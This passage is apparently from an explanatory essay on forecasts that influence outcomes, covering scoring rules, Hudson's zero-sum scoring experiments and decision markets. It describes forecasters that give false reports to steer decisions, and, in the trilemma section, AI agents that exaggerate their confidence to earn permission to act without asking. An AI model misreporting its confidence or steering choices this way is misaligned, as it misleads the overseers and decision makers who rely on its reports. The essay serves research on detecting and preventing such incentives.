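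Suppose a newspaper publishes a system's forecast of a bank run, and worried readers withdraw their money, making the chance of a run 0.3 plus half the forecast. The table uses the quadratic score.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after readers see it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Only the forecast of 0.6 is accurate after readers see it. A forecast of 1 is off by 0.2 but scores higher, because it frightens readers enough to make the run more predictable.

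Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, an inaccurate forecast can get the best expected score if readers react to forecasts in certain ways. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design scores that make the error as small as they like. With three or more outcomes, no score can do this. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors larger than 5–10% were common.

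One remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to ask what would happen in a world where nobody reads the system's forecasts. Hudson, who helped write that paper, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* to ask instead for a conditional forecast for each action people might take in response. The system's forecasts then cannot change the right answers, but they can still change which action people choose, so Othman and Sandholm's problem arises.

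Hudson illustrates both problems with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70% brings extra care and lowers the chance to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the highest expected quadratic score, 0.87. With that forecast, the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

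Now suppose the hospital asks for both conditional forecasts and chooses the option with the lower forecast chance of death. An honest system reports a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it, so the patients get extra care and the system expects a score of 0.84. If the system falsely reports a chance above 90% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the system expects 0.91. The hospital then checks only the forecast for no extra care, which is accurate.

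### Whether training would produce steering

These calculations identify the reports with the highest scores. They do not show that a system trained on those scores would learn to give those reports.

Most forecasting systems learn from past events, which their forecasts cannot change. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that such a system may never learn to choose forecasts for their effects, because doing so brings no advantage in training. Training on live events would not necessarily change this, because the usual method, gradient descent, adjusts a forecast in small steps to improve its score on the outcome that occurred and treats that outcome as fixed.

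In the bank example, suppose the system starts with a forecast of 1. Runs then happen 80% of the time, so training lowers the forecast toward 0.8. When the forecast is 0.8, runs happen 70% of the time, so training lowers it again. The forecast settles at 0.6, where it matches the actual frequency of runs, even though a forecast of 1 would earn a higher score.

A true forecast may still be harmful. In a version of the bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers react so that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. Training drifts to 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts just above, so the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

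The argument also depends on the training method. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, try out different forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. This rewards forecasts partly for their effect on the outcome, which would push the forecast toward 1 in the first bank example. The same can happen if developers try many training procedures and keep whichever produces the highest total score.

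Hudson lists four ways in which a system could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to do so:

- The system searches. It considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among systems. Developers may copy the best performers, or customers may prefer the system with the best accuracy record.
- A system trained only on past events behaves differently once it can influence the events it forecasts.
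- Developers build powerful systems by some method that doesn't use gradients at all.

In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson calls the first route the most likely and the most dangerous. A system that searches for high scores can steer without ever having been rewarded for it, as long as it can predict how people will react to its forecasts.

The third route is harder to assess. Past data contain no case in which the system gained by influencing an outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that they also contain no case in which it should have influenced an outcome and didn't. Training on these data therefore rewards the system neither for considering its forecasts' effects nor for ignoring them. The training data don't determine how the system will generalize once its forecasts start to affect outcomes.

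### Wrong forecasts without a motive

A system with no tendency to steer can still give false forecasts for untaken actions because it has too little data about them. Suppose solar plants succeed 60% of the time and wind plants 50%. The energy company's forecasting system has data on many wind plants and correctly forecasts a 50% chance of success for them. It has data on only five solar plants, two of which succeeded, so it forecasts 40% for solar. A sample of five solar plants would contain two or fewer successes about 32% of the time by chance.

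Under argmax, the company now builds only wind plants. The system's wind forecast keeps improving, but no new solar results arrive to correct its solar forecast. If four of the first five solar plants had succeeded, the system would have forecast 0.8 for solar, the company would have built more solar plants, and their results would have brought the forecast down toward 0.6. The company's choices therefore produce the results needed to correct a forecast that is too high, but a forecast that is too low may never be corrected.

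The company can't tell from the report alone whether it is seeing this error or a lie from an expert trying to steer the decision. Better payments won't remove the error, because a system that reports 0.4 is already honest about what it has learned. Hudson's zero-sum competition doesn't help either if both forecasters learned from the same five plants, because they will agree on 0.4 and neither can profit by correcting the other.

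A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a similar problem in logical inductors, which are theoretical programs that set probabilities through a market of simulated traders. A logical inductor's forecasts for untaken actions are left over from when the market was less sure which action would be taken. The commenter expects these forecasts to be fairly reasonable, but nothing guarantees it.

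Occasionally building the plant with the worse forecast would help with both problems, since it tests the expert's honesty and supplies the missing data. But *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that training takes very large amounts of data when the probability of taking an action is very small. If the company builds solar once in a thousand decisions, it needs five thousand decisions on average to double the system's five examples.

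### Hudson's simulated forecasters

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on simulated forecasters. Each decision had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences then chose an action by softmax, a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and better-looking actions a larger chance.

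The experiment's design gave forecasters an incentive to steer the decision maker's choice. For each small change to a forecast, the training program calculated how the choice would shift and included the resulting change in score. Ordinary training on past data leaves out this effect. The forecasters received the logarithmic score without dividing it by the probability of the action taken, so the randomness in the choice did not remove the reward for steering.

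The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- ordinary scoring, with nothing to prevent steering
- zero-sum scoring against an identical copy of the same model
- zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from one model, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network (a technique called dropout).

Models with ordinary scoring became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. At about the same time, the decision maker's results stopped improving, while results under both zero-sum methods kept improving. Hudson explains that steering reinforces itself. Once a forecast for some action is bad, the model scores better if the decision maker avoids that action, and it loses the incentive to correct the forecast if a correction would make the action more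 likely.

The success of the identical copy follows almost directly from the formula. If the model reports r and its copy reports c, the model's expected score is

Σᵢ Dᵢ(r) [sᵢ(r) − sᵢ(c)],

where Dᵢ is the chance of action i and sᵢ is the expected score of a forecast for it. The model could raise this total by changing the chances or by improving its forecasts. But since the copy's forecasts are the same, every bracket is zero, and changing the chances gains nothing. Only the incentive for accuracy is left.

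In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. One group stopped receiving credit for changes in the decision maker's choice, as if they were learning from past data. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well, as would be expected from the formula. Competition between two different forecasters reduced steering faster and further than either method, and gave the decision maker better results, though only its advantage over the first method was statistically significant. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster then gains if the disputed action is taken.

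The results changed little when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or trained the models on past data first. They are good evidence that zero-sum scoring works on a small model that would otherwise learn to steer. But Hudson supplied an incentive to steer that ordinary training may lack, so the results are not evidence that a language model would learn to steer in ordinary training. Hudson considers the theorems the main result because they concern systems that act more like agents than the ones available for testing.

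### Learners that could go either way

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) let simulated traders learn from their scores and did not calculate for them how a report would change the decision. A decision maker chooses between two urns, hoping to get a "red" urn, in which two thirds of the balls are red, rather than a "blue" urn, in which one third are. A trader draws one ball from one urn, sees its color and updates the market's forecasts for both urns. The trader's reward is the amount by which this update improves the logarithmic score for the chosen urn.

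Suppose the market starts at 0.5 for urn A and 0.7 for urn B, and the trader draws a red ball from A. The chance that A is a red urn rises to 2/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the decision maker still chooses B, and the trader earns nothing because they know nothing new about B. But if the trader also lowers B's forecast to just below 2/3, the decision maker chooses A and the trader expects to earn about 0.057.

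Wang and Pfeiffer found that some traders learned this trick when the decision maker always took the urn with the better forecast, but most learned to report accurately, even though they earned less that way. Which behavior a trader learned depended on its random starting settings.

No trader learned the equivalent strategy for blue balls. A blue ball lowers A's chance to 1/3, so the trader would have to push B's forecast from 0.7 to below 1/3 to get A chosen. Any smaller reduction leaves B chosen and makes the trader's forecast for B less accurate. A learner that improves by small steps therefore stops before it reaches a false forecast that is profitable. Wang and Pfeiffer see the traders' honesty as a sign of the limits of their learning method, and suggest that a method that searches more widely could find the best strategies. This fits Hudson's view that search is the most likely route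 to steering.

When three traders took part in a row, each with a separate ball, the first overstated the chances of both urns and took most of the pay. The other two corrected this, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as in a market with honest incentives. Wang and Pfeiffer also ran markets that chose the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided the scores by those probabilities. Traders there quickly learned to report accurately and earned similar amounts, but the decision maker lost some successes by deliberately taking the worse urn.

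### When confidence earns permission to act

AI agents now carry out tasks as well as forecast, and an overseer may let an agent act alone only if the agent reports enough confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* models this arrangement with an agent whose payoff combines a strictly proper score for its stated confidence and a reward for work that the overseer approves.

Suppose a coding agent may change a program without asking when it reports at least a 0.8 chance of success. Its score falls by the square of the error in its stated confidence and rises by 0.04 if its work is approved. If the true chance is 0.65, reporting 0.8 lowers the score by 0.0225 and raises it by 0.04. The agent therefore scores best by exaggerating whenever the true chance is between 0.6 and 0.8. If approval added only 0.01, it would exaggerate only between 0.7 and 0.8.

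The trilemma of the title is that an agent can't be as helpful, as well calibrated and as independent as possible all at once if there are tasks it can't do reliably. It can have any two of these properties. An agent that asks permission when unsure gives up independence, one that exaggerates gives up calibration, and one that chooses safer but less useful actions gives up helpfulness. The paper also shows that an overseer needs on the order of 1/Δ² results to detect an exaggeration of size Δ, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many results.

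This is closely related to the 2010 theorem, and the paper groups the two together. In both cases, the expert's report affects a decision, which gives the expert a reason to care about more than accuracy. But the proof about Ada and Ben depended on a forecast that the company never checked, whereas the agent here makes one forecast per task, and that forecast is always scored in the model. Without the reward for approval, honesty would be strictly best.

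The agent is more like the expert who earned nothing for advising a company not to build. That company could restore honesty by paying a flat fee, but the trilemma paper treats the reward for approved work as the agent's own stake, which the overseer doesn't pay. The paper concludes that the overseer can't use randomized decisions with corrected scores as a remedy. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the overseer's best policy is a sharp threshold, which encourages exaggeration.

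The paper tested its predictions on openly available models in 540 configurations, using Best-of-N selection, in which a model produces several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. All five hypotheses held, and they held again on two other model families. The reported effects ranged from 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations, although according to the paper, its estimation method inflates the largest. Because Best-of-N selection doesn't retrain the model, the experiment is better evidence about which answers score highest under such a reward than about what a model would learn from it.

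### People and real markets

Simulated traders that learn in small steps may not find a profitable lie that a person would see immediately. People may tell the truth even when lying would earn them more, or may not notice the opportunity to lie. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel have studied manipulation in conditional decision markets in the laboratory, where an experimenter can set the true probabilities and therefore recognize a false forecast without waiting for any outcome.

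Steering is harder to detect in a real market. Holzmeister and colleagues used a decision market to select online experiments for replication. Nobody knows the true chance that a study will replicate, and only the selected studies produce a result. Accurate prices for those studies would not rule out steering, because traders could have pushed down the prices of the others. To check, researchers would have to replicate a random sample of the unselected studies as well. They would need many such replications, because a single success or failure is weak evidence about whether a price of 0.3 should have been 0.5.
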